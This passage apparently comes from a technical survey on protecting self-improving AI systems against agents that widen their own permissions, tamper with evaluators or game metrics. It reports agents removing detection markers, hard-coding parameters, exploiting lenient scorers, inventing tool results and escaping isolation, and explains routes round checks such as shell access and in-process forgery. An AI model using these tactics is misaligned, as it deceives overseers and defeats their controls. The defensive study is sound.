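| `writeRoots` | Scope | Directories that the agent's file tools may write to |
| `allowFrom` | Scope | Who may send the agent messages |
| `server.host` | Scope | Network address where the agent accepts calls from other programs |
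| `server.tokenEnv` | Scope | Name of the variable holding the token that callers must present |
| `policy.deny` | Gate | Commands that the agent may not run |
| `untrusted.onMutate` | Gate | Whether the agent may write after reading untrusted content |

The tool rejects every new value for the first five fields, even one that would narrow the agent's limits, because it cannot always determine whether a change narrows or widens them. For `untrusted.onMutate`, it rejects only the value that turns the safeguard off.

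The check also blocks requests from the agent's owner, because the tool cannot distinguish them from a stranger's when both appear as text in a conversation. An owner who wants to widen a limit has to edit the file directly. This restriction matters most for the list of permitted senders. If the agent could extend that list, someone could send a message persuading the agent to add them.

#### The experiment

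Hossain and Mahmud wrote 18 requests, all of which gave the agent permission to change its settings. Six asked directly for a change to a protected field. Six described only a goal, such as calling the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, and changing a protected field was the shortest way to reach it. The other six were controls that asked for legitimate changes. Hossain and Mahmud tested OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, with reasoning switched off, and Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model.

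They compared six arrangements. One had no protection. Three relied on a prompt, which named the forbidden fields, described the forbidden effects without naming any field, or did both. The last two used the check, once with neutral tool descriptions and once with the real ones, which name the protected fields. For every case they recorded whether the model attempted a protected write and whether a protected value was in the file afterwards. These are the results for the OpenAI model:

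| Arrangement | Saved, direct requests | Saved, goal-only requests | Attempted, all | Saved, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 17 of 36 | 8 of 36 | 25 | 25 of 72 |
| Prompt naming fields | 0 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 10 | 10 of 72 |
| Prompt describing effects | 19 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 19 | 19 of 72 |
| Prompt with both | 1 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 4 | 4 of 36 |
| Check, neutral descriptions | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 26 | 0 of 72 |
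| Check, real descriptions | 0 of 36 | 0 of 35 | 25 | 0 of 71 |

With no protection, the model saved a protected value in 25 of 72 cases. In five of six attempts at the wifi request, it made the agent reachable from the local network, although the request never mentioned the field that controls this. Hossain and Mahmud call this compliance rather than initiative, because the user wanted an outcome and had given permission to change settings. The home-directory incident did not recur in 24 attempts. The study is good evidence that models will widen permissions when that is the easiest way to do a job, but it offers little evidence that they seek wider permissions for their own sake. A proposer in a self-improving system is in a similar position, since it has a standing instruction to make changes and a score to raise.

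Each prompt worked only for requests in its own vocabulary. The prompt that named the fields stopped all the direct requests, which used those names, but had no effect on requests that described a goal. The prompt that described the effects did the reverse. Combining both texts reduced the saved writes from 12 of 36 with no protection to 4 of 36 in the same run. A request to use a token from a password-management program still led to a protected write in two of six attempts. A designer who relies on a prompt has to foresee how people will word requests for forbidden changes, and a check on the write itself avoids that problem.

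Across both models, the check let no protected writes through in 167 protected cases, although the models attempted one in 65 of them. That result follows from the code, because the tool never saves a write it refuses. The attempts are more informative because they show that the check had something to stop. The OpenAI model attempted a protected write about as often with the check (36% of cases) as with no protection (35%), so it might well use another route to the file if it had one.

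The check does not seem to have interfered with legitimate changes. The OpenAI model completed 42 of 67 control requests (63%) with the check and 21 of 36 (58%) without any protection. Both rates are low mainly because the model often misunderstood the configuration format, so they give only a rough estimate of any interference.

#### How far the result goes

Hossain and Mahmud also looked for ways around their check. They sent 17 hand-written changes through the tool, which refused nine and saved eight. One of the eight made it possible to use a shell, a tool for running arbitrary commands. The other seven did not widen any limit. They then gave the OpenAI model 17 requests written to find gaps. With no protection, the model saved a protected value in 31 of 51 cases. With the check, it tried to do so in 33 of 98 cases and never succeeded.

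The shell is a serious exception because an agent can use it to rewrite the configuration file directly, bypassing the check in the configuration tool. Under Hossain and Mahmud's own rule, a capability that gives the agent another way to change a scope field counts as scope, but their check does not apply this rule to the shell and so lets the agent turn one on. A second check when the software loads the file would close the gap, but they have not built it. Their guarantee therefore covers only changes made through the configuration tool. Since coding agents usually have a shell, this check would protect little in most self-improving systems without stronger enforcement at a lower level.

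The study is also small, covering only two models, six protected fields and six wordings of each type of request. Repeated attempts at the same wording are not independent, so 36 cases provide about as much evidence as a number closer to six independent ones. The agent was also handling ordinary requests, not searching for better scores. A proposer that tries hundreds of edits would have far more chances to get past a prompt that failed in one case out of nine.

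Hossain and Mahmud extend the rule, by argument alone, to agents that configure other agents. A protected field belongs to somebody strictly above the agent doing the configuring, so a meta agent may give another agent new abilities but may not widen its reach or lift its own limits. *L3M* similarly arranges permissions in a tree, and no permission covers writing to another agent's standing instructions. An agent can only propose improvements to them on its own branch. *L3M* also calls for somebody other than the optimiser to hold the specification and the evaluation criteria. Its source code includes machine-checked proofs, and an optimiser that could weaken a theorem or add an assumption could get its proofs accepted without improving anything.

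### Enforcement outside the tool

An operating system checks the account behind a write, whichever program makes it. If the account lacks permission, the system refuses the write whether it comes from a shell command, a script or a configuration tool. That makes this kind of control much closer to Anderson's reference monitor. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* distinguishes read-only isolation by the operating system, which blocks direct tampering with evaluators and logs, from tracking the origin of memories and learned rules, which mostly detects problems after they have happened.

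On Unix-like systems, a file's owner can restore their own write permission, so marking the scorer read-only does not protect it if the candidate's account owns it. An account that can write to a directory can also usually delete and replace a read-only file there. A read-only mount avoids both problems by making a whole directory tree unwritable, as long as the candidate lacks the administrator privileges needed to change the mount.

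A container can go further and leave out the protected files. Ganesan runs the Infinity Machine's agents in fresh sandboxes, either in local containers or with a cloud provider. The local containers have no network access and a read-only root file system, and they contain neither the kernel's files nor the hidden data. Because the scorer is not in the container, an agent cannot overwrite it, and the designers don't have to predict every command that might reach it.

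Hossain and Mahmud saw a similar benefit from leaving out a tool. In a side experiment, they gave a model read-only tools and one tool for lifting that restriction. On 24 tasks where the correct first step was to read something or do nothing, the OpenAI model scored 91.7% with the extra tool and 100% without it. Its errors were needless attempts to lift the restriction. The difference is only two tasks, but it suggests that a model given a way to lift a restriction may use it even when the task does not require it.

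Containers on one machine share an operating system, and a flaw in it could let a program escape its container. Some containers also need network access. In the Infinity Machine's autonomous mode, the agent that chooses a research problem and the agent that audits its verifier have network access because they must find out whether the problem is still open. The agent that independently checks the final result does not need network access, so it has none.

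Having a separate service decide what the candidate may do protects the permissions even if the candidate takes over its whole sandbox. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for experiments on self-improvement, gives each run a key with permissions and a budget, which every service checks on every call. The operator can withdraw a service entirely, or can fix a setting, restrict it to certain values or leave it open. For an experiment on the harness alone, the operator withdraws the training service and the service for calling other models. The agent can then freely rewrite its own files, but no edit there will restore its access to training. To regain access, it would need a flaw in the service or another run's key. The protection is strongest when the service runs on a different machine, under credentials that never enter the sandbox.

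### Indirect authority

All these controls concern what the candidate can write directly. A candidate has indirect authority over an object when it cannot write to that object but can control what another component writes there. It usually gets this authority through something it shares with a trusted component.

A service identifies its callers by the credentials they present, so if the candidate and the recorder use the same database password, the database will accept invented scores from the candidate, even if the two run under separate accounts or in separate containers. Credentials can be shared by accident, because programs usually inherit the environment variables of whatever started them. If an operator keeps keys in those variables and launches the agent from the same session, the agent may receive all of them.

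Shared storage can let a candidate change the scorer without touching its code. Suppose the scorer's code is in a protected container, but the scorer installs its libraries from a cache that the candidate's container can also write to. The candidate can then change how the scorer behaves by altering a library in the cache. The operator can prevent this by giving the scorer its own cache and checking each library against a known hash.

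The boundary is hardest to enforce when a privileged service acts on the candidate's behalf. Security engineers call such a service a confused deputy when it misuses its authority for somebody else. The agent in Hossain and Mahmud's study could become one, since a stranger who cannot edit its configuration could ask the agent to do so. The orchestrator in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* is a deputy by design, because it applies edits that other models draft. Those models have no write tools or outside connections and cannot delegate work, so every edit passes through the one component that can write files. If a proposal could choose which file the orchestrator edits, the drafting model would in effect have the orchestrator's permissions. The system limits each draft to a small structured patch for the target prompt, which makes a request to edit another file much easier to refuse.

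The Infinity Machine has a deputy too. An agent can ask for a new tool. A second agent writes the tool and its tests, and the kernel runs the tests before the first agent may use the tool. Passing shows that the tool works in the tested cases, but doesn't show that it is safe to run with the kernel's permissions. In general, a deputy should check each request against the requester's permissions, because its own would allow almost anything.

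Some designers accept shared infrastructure if the permissions are right. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) describes Praxa, a system whose optimiser may revise an agent's instructions but cannot edit the tools, credentials, policies or promotion mechanism used to judge the result. According to the paper, the optimiser, the evaluator and the release decision remain separate even when they share infrastructure. This is possible only if every shared service keeps its users apart. The reported comparison provides little evidence on whether the separation holds, because it tested a ready-made candidate without running the optimiser.

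### Network isolation and outside organisations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly isolated environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could communicate because they shared a package repository that did not separate its users. Blocking direct internet access is not enough to isolate a workload that can still reach shared services. Each of those services is part of the boundary, so a designer has to secure it as carefully as the sandbox.

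OpenAI drew similar lessons in its technical report. Many of its workloads had shared one credential for the repository, and it has since removed that credential from new workloads. It also concluded that a workload must not be able to change its own network limits, and that several independent controls should enforce them. Controls that rely on the same service can fail together, so a container and a firewall add little to each other if both depend on a repository that the candidate can take over.

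The investigation also shows how much an outside organisation can depend on the developer it examines. METR, which evaluates AI systems, took no payment for the work, and OpenAI gave METR's investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which they analysed largely with the help of AI agents. However, OpenAI set the period under investigation, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report. An outside body judging candidates in a self-improving system would be in much the same position if the developer supplied all its evidence. Its staff could prevent the candidate from altering their verdict, but they would also need direct access to the records on which they based it.

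## Development metrics and the code that computes them

The development metric is the score that a proposer sees and tries to raise while it works. An ordinary program usually computes this score, so a candidate can raise it by changing anything the program depends on, even if the scoring script itself is protected.

### From the candidate's run to the stored score

In the example layout, a candidate fixes a bug in `scratch/`, the scoring code in `dev/` runs the tests, and the recorder stores a number in `logs/` for the acceptance gate to read. The candidate could alter that number at five points in this process.

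| Point on the path | How a candidate could alter the score | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer code | Edit the script or a library that it imports | Run a copy that only the operator can change |
| Test files | Delete a failing test or weaken what it checks | Take the tests from `dev/`, never from the working copy |
| Scoring process | Load code that changes the scorer's functions in memory | Run the candidate's code in a different process |
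| Output | Print text that looks like a list of passed tests | Read results from a channel that the candidate's code cannot write to |
| Stored result | Overwrite the number | Let only the recorder write there |

The scoring process and its output are the easiest to overlook, because a candidate can interfere with them without editing a protected file. A Python test normally imports the code it tests, so the test and the candidate's patch run in the same process. Code in the patch could replace the function that compares answers, or end the process early with the exit code that signals success. File permissions don't prevent either of these, because both happen in memory.

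A safer procedure keeps the candidate's code away from the step that computes the score:

1. Stop the candidate, including any background processes, and copy out the artefact it produced, such as a patch or an answer file.
2. Start a fresh environment from clean files and add only the artefact.
3. Run the candidate's code there on the test inputs, without the expected answers, and save what it returns as plain data.
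4. Compare that data with the expected answers in a second process, which never loads anything the candidate wrote.
5. Send the score and the raw output to the recorder.

Running the code and checking its answers separately is simple for a program that takes an input and returns an output. But many unit tests call functions inside a program and inspect its internal state, so they have to share a process with the patch. A fresh environment still protects the test files, but a hostile patch could forge the result. Adding some tests that run the whole program from outside would make forgery much easier to notice.

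Scoring is easiest when the artefact is only data. The Infinity Machine's verifier grades a sorting network by reading a list of comparisons, so it doesn't need to run the agent's code. For machine-learning tasks, the kernel can retrain the model from the submitted code, so the score doesn't depend on the agent's own training run.

The kernel also stores the verifier's raw output and recomputes scores from it on demand, so Ganesan can correct a scoring formula without rerunning every old solution. He has needed to do this because honest mistakes happen in scoring too. In a chip-design task, his program read the number of design-rule violations from the first attempt at routing the wires instead of the last.

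### Which protection stops which attack

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured how well different protections work. They gave language-model agents three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying small images, and judging whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. Each task came in a workspace with a training script, an evaluation script and test data. The agent worked by proposing patches to the files there.

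An agent could raise its reported score without training a better model. It could edit the evaluation script, which Atinafu and Cohen call evaluator tampering, or let the training script read the test data, which they call leakage. They logged the files each script opened. When they protected the evaluation, they computed the score with a clean copy of the evaluation code kept outside the workspace.

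They tried scripted attacks under four trust settings, with 120 episodes for each setting and model.

| Trust setting | Evaluator tampering | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| `mutable`: no protection | Always succeeded | Always succeeded |
| `evalhashlock`: score comes from the clean copy | Never succeeded | Always succeeded |
| `train_deny`: training code cannot read test data | Always succeeded | Never succeeded |
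| `full_locked`: both protections | Never succeeded | Never succeeded |

The `evalhashlock` setting lets the agent edit the evaluation script in its workspace, but the score no longer depends on that file. The file is therefore outside $D(c)$, the set of things that affect the decision. Write restrictions cannot stop leakage because it requires only read access, so an operator has to restrict reading separately.

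The scripts attempted both attacks every time, so these all-or-nothing results mostly confirm that the protections worked as designed. Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents whose prompt asked only for a better metric. About half of those episodes included an attempt to tamper with the evaluator, and none included a logged attempt at leakage. Half of the episodes ended with a compromised score when the score came from the agent's evaluation script, and none did when it came from the clean copy.

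That rate is weak evidence of how often current agents tamper. The models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 7 billion, both far weaker than the models in recent self-improving systems. Any patch to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. The rate also combines two agent designs. It was one half for both models, as it would be if one design always edited the script and the other never did. The finding of no leakage is also uncertain, because the logging could miss files that a subprocess opened.

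The control runs, in which the agent changed nothing, produced no false alarms. Without protection, however, the reported and reference scores still disagreed in 7 of 120 episodes with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but not proof of tampering. Full protection added about 2% to the median runtime of the control runs. With working agents, scoring from the clean copy added 25% to 31%, which seems reasonable for a score that the agent cannot rewrite.

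### When the candidate writes the evidence

Even a scorer that no candidate can edit gives wrong results if the candidate controls the evidence the scorer reads. This happened in an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The system starts with one coding agent, built on a fixed language model, and keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code. On each iteration it picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions with high scores and few descendants. The parent studies logs of its own performance, proposes a feature and adds it to its own code. The agents cannot edit the code that manages the archive and picks parents.

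Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that 80 iterations raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 20% to 50%. In a separate experiment, they asked the system to fix a fault in the agent. When the context grew very long, the agent's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one example, it described six passing tests it had never run.

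To detect invented tool use, Zhang, Hu and colleagues had the agent's code write markers into the log, with the tool's name, input and result, whenever the agent really used a tool. If a marker turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each version of the agent attempted three tasks. On each task, it could earn one point for showing no sign of invented tool use, and then a second if the model used tools in all its calls. The final score was the average over the tasks, so the maximum was 2.

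Version 96, one of the two best versions from 150 iterations, scored 1.67 legitimately. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls, and later edits removed invented tool use from the model's text. The other, version 114, scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had not solved the problem. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector found no markers in the model's text and gave the full score.

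The edit looked like routine cleanup. It replaced the marked entries with a single structured record of the tool's name, input and result. The comment above the new code mentioned using a structured format instead of text markers. A reviewer who didn't know how the detector worked could easily have approved it.

The agent had not edited the detector and could not read it while modifying itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could read the detector, so hiding it helped but did not solve the problem. The agent could still cheat because the score depended on the log, and the candidate could edit the code that wrote the log, so its write authority included part of $D(c)$.

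A component outside the candidate can fix this by recording the tool calls, as the Infinity Machine's kernel does. The scorer could then compare each tool call the model describes with that record, and removing markers from the agent's code would not affect the comparison. Candidates could still keep their own logs. Version 96's ancestors benefited from better logging, so forbidding all changes to logs would have blocked a useful edit along with the harmful one.

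Zhang, Hu and colleagues also suggest giving such systems an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. That part would need its own source of evidence, or a candidate could mislead it in the same way.

This was one version in one run, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. It also doesn't show that the model intended to cheat, because a search that favours high scores would favour this edit even if the model had made it only to tidy the log.

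### Tampering and gaming

Zhang, Hu and colleagues call the marker case objective hacking, a term that covers both tampering and gaming. Atinafu and Cohen describe the two as separate lines of earlier research. Research on specification gaming examines systems that raise a convenient measure without achieving the goal behind it. Research on tampering, including *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* by Tom Everitt and colleagues, examines interference with the channel that delivers the reward.

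The distinction matters because taking away write access helps against tampering, while gaming calls for a better metric. Removing the markers was tampering, because the same invented tool calls would have scored lower with the original log.

All four gaming incidents that Ganesan reports happened while the scorers were in the protected kernel. One task was to build the smallest transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, that could add two ten-digit numbers, with fewer parameters earning a higher score. A proposer rewrote four of its model's five parameters as constants in the program and delivered a "one-parameter" model. Ganesan then changed the rule to count such constants, which brought the model's count back to five.

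Another task asked for a quantum error-correcting code on seven qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, with as large a dimension $K$ as possible. A valid code needed an error $r$ below $10^{-9}$. The scorer gave partial credit to anything worse, using the formula

$$K - 1 + 0.999 \cdot \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{-\log_{10} r}{9}\right),$$

where clip keeps the value between 0 and 1. A proposer submitted an attempt with $K = 25$ and $r = 0.072$, which is nowhere near a valid code. The formula gave it about 24.13, more than the 24 for a genuine code with $K = 24$. Ganesan's corrected formula gives partial credit only when $r$ is below 0.01.

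The other two incidents happened in a search for planets in telescope data. A planet that passes in front of its star dims the star slightly, and a scoring program called the referee checked each claimed dip. Proposers got credit for dips of 500% to 1200%, although a star cannot lose more than 100% of its light. They also submitted about 90 easily found pairs of stars that eclipse each other. When Ganesan made the referee stricter, the score of the same catalogue fell from 94.5 to 30.5 on the public data and from 77.5 to 21.75 on the hidden data. The hidden score had been inflated too, presumably because the checks on hidden data were also too lenient.

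In the next planet-search session, a proposer wrote in its notebook that credit for some types of claim had reached a limit, while credit for single events had no limit. It then submitted 240 single events and 39 "transits" of two events each, using the gap between the two events as the period. In response, Ganesan required at least three events for a transit and limited the credit for the other types.

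Such gains can make up a noticeable share of apparent progress. In Ganesan's first fourteen campaigns, 39 of 104 recorded runs scored higher than the solution they started from. In eight of those 39, at least part of the gain came from a flaw in the scorer that he later corrected.

In two of the four incidents, the proposers' reports described the exploit before Ganesan found it in the scores. He recommends reading these reports as an easy way to detect gaming, though this depends on proposers continuing to disclose what they did. He credits hidden data and careful testing of the scorers, rather than better prompts, with keeping the results valid. The final version of the planet referee accepted 47 of 60 known planet candidates from one catalogue and none of 80 random false claims.

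### A protected score that pointed the wrong way

Keeping candidates away from a scorer also preserves any mistakes already in it. In one of the Infinity Machine's autonomous runs, an agent called the scout set the task of sorting 31 inputs with fewer comparisons than the record of 180. The kernel converted the number of comparisons $v$ into a score,

$$s(v) = \frac{v - b}{a - b},$$

where $a$ is the number that scores 1 and $b$ is the number that scores 0. The scout should have entered $a = 175$ and $b = 186$, but it entered them the wrong way round.

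| Comparisons | Intended score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 186 | 0 | 1 |
| 180 (the record) | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 179 (a new record) | 0.636 | 0.364 |

A record-breaking network would have scored lower than the one it improved on, and the final report would have omitted it because the system reports the highest-scoring solution.

The kernel's eight known cases and the second agent's 23 attempted exploits showed that the verifier accepted the right networks and counted their comparisons correctly. They did not test whether a better network got a higher score. The second agent assumed that it did and gave the record's score as 0.545. The agent that wrote the report noticed that the stored score was 0.4545 but did not find out why.

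The mistake did no harm, because no proposer found a network with 179 comparisons and none submitted a larger one. Comparing the scores of two known cases would have revealed it, because a valid network with 186 comparisons scored higher than a valid one with 180. Ganesan recommends adding that check. He had made the same mistake himself on the chip-design task, but cancelled the session before any proposer ran.

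An agent with write access to the score might have corrected the mistake, but it could have helped without that access by reporting the problem. In other tasks, proposers reported faults in the operator's set-up, including a verifier that crashed because parts of its template were still blank. A system can let agents report a faulty metric while leaving the decision to change it with someone else.

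### Who may change the metric

A fixed metric may have held Hyperagents back. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues report in a blog post that their own searches with a fixed evaluator also stalled. Once all candidates did about equally well, the score no longer showed which ones were worth developing. Some work, such as writing research papers, has no automatic test.

A system that revises its own evaluation criteria could improve its scores by lowering its standards. Pu and colleagues warn that higher scores may then reflect a change in what the system measures. This is most likely if the system chooses a new metric by how well its current agent scores on it. According to *DecoEvo*, which describes a method for improving an agent and its grading rubric together, apparent progress can then come from making the rubric easier to satisfy.

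#### Replacing an evaluator at fixed points

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes a system that lets a meta-agent edit both the agents that do the work and the language-model agents that grade it. The search runs in epochs, and the same frozen evaluator grades every candidate within an epoch. At the end of each epoch, fixed code tests the evaluator and its challengers on an anchor, a held-out dataset with known answers, such as human grades for mathematical proofs. A challenger replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on this test.

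The comparison is deliberately cautious. If an evaluator has judged $S$ anchor examples correctly and $F$ incorrectly, the code uses a low quantile of the distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(1+S, 1+F)$ instead of the raw success rate. An evaluator with a short record therefore needs a higher success rate than one with a long record. Let $Q(e)$ be the exact score of evaluator $e$ on the anchor, and suppose that every estimate is within $\eta$ of it. Then

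$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta,$$

so a replacement can lower accuracy on the anchor only by an amount that comes from estimation error.

When the evaluator is replaced, the code deletes every score that depended on the old one and grades old versions again when the search returns to them. Otherwise, the system would compare candidates on two different metrics. In a control experiment where Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking.

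The system did better than a similar search whose evaluators stayed fixed. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, its best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the other search. The changing reviewer added a second score to the benchmark's fixed tests rather than replacing them. In paper writing, where the reviewer supplied the whole score, a panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of the system's papers, compared with 21.8% from a search of about the same cost. One of the four reviewers came from the system itself, but the gain is similar without it, from 25.7% to 42.0%. No human judged the papers in this comparison, so the gain may partly reflect preferences that automated reviewers share.

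The results on mathematical proofs were closer. The best agent averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the search with fixed evaluators and 4.07 for a hand-built system. The hand-built system still produced more proofs that were fully correct. Iacob and colleagues describe all of these as early results from short runs.

Another way to change the evaluation is to change the tasks. In a robotics experiment, the system designed rewards for training a simulated robot to walk, and in later epochs the robot faced a progressively larger obstacle. The test was whether the same designs could teach the robot to jump. All five searches with the growing obstacle produced a jumping robot, compared with three of five when the task stayed the same. Five searches per method are too few to establish a difference, but making tasks harder is less likely to lower standards than rewriting the scorer.

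#### Building a metric from a few examples

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider applications that have no reliable metric. Their system, Double Ratchet, builds one by combining small detectors, each for a particular flaw in the agent's output. It searches for combinations that agree with ten reference items, and an audit tests the resulting metric on further items that the search never reads. Meanwhile, another loop uses the metric to improve the agent's skills.

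Across coding, database queries and report writing, the agent achieved 88% to 110% of the improvement it would have made with the true answers or the best available rubric. Removing the safeguards tied to the reference items left the metric unable to detect anything useful.

Ten items are so few that a metric that judges each one correctly 80% of the time would agree with all ten about one time in nine, and a search that tries many metrics will find some that agree by luck. The audit on unseen items is therefore essential. The audit was still not enough for report writing, where the evolved skills gamed the rubric until an independent judge detected this. Adding or changing one detector fixed the problem, and a judge then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77% of the comparisons that were not ties.

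#### Where the authority lies

These systems let software write new metrics, but something else decides whether to adopt them. *SkillCoach* (2026) describes a similar division for rubrics that grade how well agents use their skills.

| System | Who writes a new metric | What decides whether to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity Machine, normal mode | The operator, or an agent that proposes one | The operator |
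| Infinity Machine, autonomous mode | The scout agent | The kernel, after its tests and an audit by another agent |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The meta-agent | Fixed code, using the anchor |
| Double Ratchet | The metric search | Agreement with the reference items, with an audit on unseen ones |
| SkillCoach | A language model that proposes changes | A gate written in code, using up to five held-out records of agent runs |

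An evaluator in these systems is effectively another candidate, so the rule about write access applies to it too. It may change, but neither it nor its author may edit the reference data or the code that compares it with other evaluators. Under that condition, the evidence supports changing a metric at set points, provided the system then regrades old versions. The evidence does not support letting a candidate change the metric currently used to grade it.

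Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring the metric to labelled examples limits it to what those examples can measure. Agents may also learn to produce work unlike any of the examples, and nobody has checked the evaluator's accuracy on such work. Some of their automated reviewers, for instance, accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues responded by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted, which produced a reviewer about equally strict with both kinds of paper. That reward treats accepting even a good AI-written paper as a mistake, and only the labelled papers in the anchor discourage a reviewer from rejecting everything.

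## Hidden acceptance tests

The decision to keep a candidate can rest on a separate test, whose contents the proposer never sees, instead of the development metric. Like the test data in Atinafu and Cohen's experiments, this test needs protection from reading as well as from changes. A candidate that can read the answers can store them and return them without editing anything outside its own files. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent that did this with tests it could read. It delivered a 2,900-line hash table that stored the test inputs instead of a working compiler.

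The operator has to keep the hidden tests out of the candidate's sandbox and the proposer's prompts, along with anything that would reveal them, such as error messages and logs from the hidden test runs.

### What each verdict gives away

Even a proposer that cannot read the tests gets information about them each time the gate accepts or rejects a candidate. Suppose the hidden test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the gate accepts any candidate that gets more of them right than the current version. The current version gives a fixed list of answers without reading the questions. The proposer flips the first answer and submits the result. The gate accepts the change only if the new answer is right, so either decision reveals the correct answer. If the proposer repeats this for each question, after 100 proposals the candidate answers all of them correctly but would do no better than chance on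 new ones. Any search that keeps whatever passes will drift in the same direction, though more slowly, even if the proposer doesn't plan it.

The possible damage depends on how many different candidates the verdicts could lead to. Suppose the operator draws $n$ hidden tasks at random from the work the system is meant to do, and $M$ different candidates could face them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, there is a probability of at least $1-\beta$ that no candidate's score exceeds its true pass rate by more than

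$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\beta)}{2n}}.$$

With 100 tasks and $\beta = 0.05$, the bound is 19 points for 50 candidates that the proposer wrote in advance. If the proposer writes each candidate after seeing the earlier verdicts, 50 rounds could lead to about $2^{50}$ different candidates, and the bound rises to 43 points. If the gate accepts at most four times in those 50 rounds, only about 251,000 different candidates could be accepted, and their bound is 28 points. These are worst cases, but they show that a gate reveals less about the hidden tests when it rarely accepts.

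### The best of many equal candidates

Picking the highest score exaggerates progress even if the proposer learns nothing from the verdicts. Suppose every candidate has a true pass rate of 50%. On 100 hidden tasks, the standard error of one score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05,$$

or 5 points. The largest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 50 equally good candidates should therefore score about 61%, which is 11 points better than it is.

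| Equal candidates tested | Expected excess of the best score, 100 tasks | Expected excess, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 3.8 points |
| 50 | 11.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 6.3 points |

More tasks help only slowly. Getting the excess for 50 candidates down to one point would take about 12,600 tasks.

The calculation assumes that candidates pass and fail independently. Real candidates often descend from the same version and pass many of the same tasks, which makes the excess smaller but does not eliminate it. Write protection has no effect on the excess, which arises even when nobody edits the test.

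A loop that accepts every new record score will also appear to improve steadily even when it isn't improving. If equally good candidates are tested one after another, the $k$th has a $1/k$ chance of beating all the earlier ones, ignoring ties. Fifty such candidates produce, on average, about 3.5 new records after the first score.

### Two algorithms for reusing a hidden test

Statisticians call data that they keep back for checking a holdout. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed how to reuse one safely in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their algorithm, Thresholdout, takes a training set that the analyst can see, a holdout, a threshold $T$, a noise rate and a budget $B$. In a self-improving system, the development tasks would be the training set and the hidden tasks the holdout. For each candidate, the algorithm works as follows:

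1. Compute the pass rate on the development tasks and on the hidden tasks.
2. If the two rates differ by less than $T$, give or take some random noise, return the development rate.
3. Otherwise, return the hidden rate with a little noise added, and subtract one from $B$.
4. When $B$ reaches zero, stop answering.

The proposer already has the development rate, so an answer from step 2 adds little information except that the candidate has not overfitted. The proposer gets more information only when the two rates disagree, and it can get this information at most $B$ times. The noise makes it hard to work out the result of any single task. The technique comes from differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics about a dataset without exposing individual records.

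Suppose the proposer submits $m$ candidates, and the operator wants every answer to be within $\tau$ of the true pass rate with probability at least $1-\beta$. As long as fewer than $B$ candidates have misleading development scores, the number of hidden tasks needed is, up to a constant and smaller logarithmic factors,

$$n \approx \frac{\sqrt{B}\,\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}.$$

The number of candidates hardly matters, because the required holdout size grows only with its logarithm. The number of overfitted candidates matters more, although doubling the holdout allows four times as many. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this quadratic limit as a drawback and proposes a mechanism that gives only yes-or-no answers.

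Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, address machine-learning competitions, whose entrants can see their score on a public leaderboard and submit again. The Ladder stores the best published score $R$ and uses a fixed step $\eta$:

1. Score the new submission on the hidden data.
2. If the score beats $R$ by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and publish it as the new $R$.
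3. Otherwise, publish the old $R$ again.

With a step of 5 points, flipping one answer at a time no longer works, because one answer in 100 cannot move the score far enough to change $R$. The published score can also rise only about $1/\eta$ times, so there are relatively few histories that an entrant could see. Blum and Hardt's proof depends on this, as *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) explains: it counts how long a description the algorithm's whole transcript needs. For $k$ submissions and a well-chosen step, the error in the best published score is at most of the order of

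$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

This guarantee covers only the best score so far, not the score of every submission. That is enough for an acceptance gate, which only has to compare a candidate with the current version. Parallel searches weaken the guarantee. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), keeping the error within $\varepsilon$ when an entrant holds $M$ accounts takes about $M/\varepsilon^3$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Several proposers that share their results but query the hidden test separately would be much like one entrant with several accounts.

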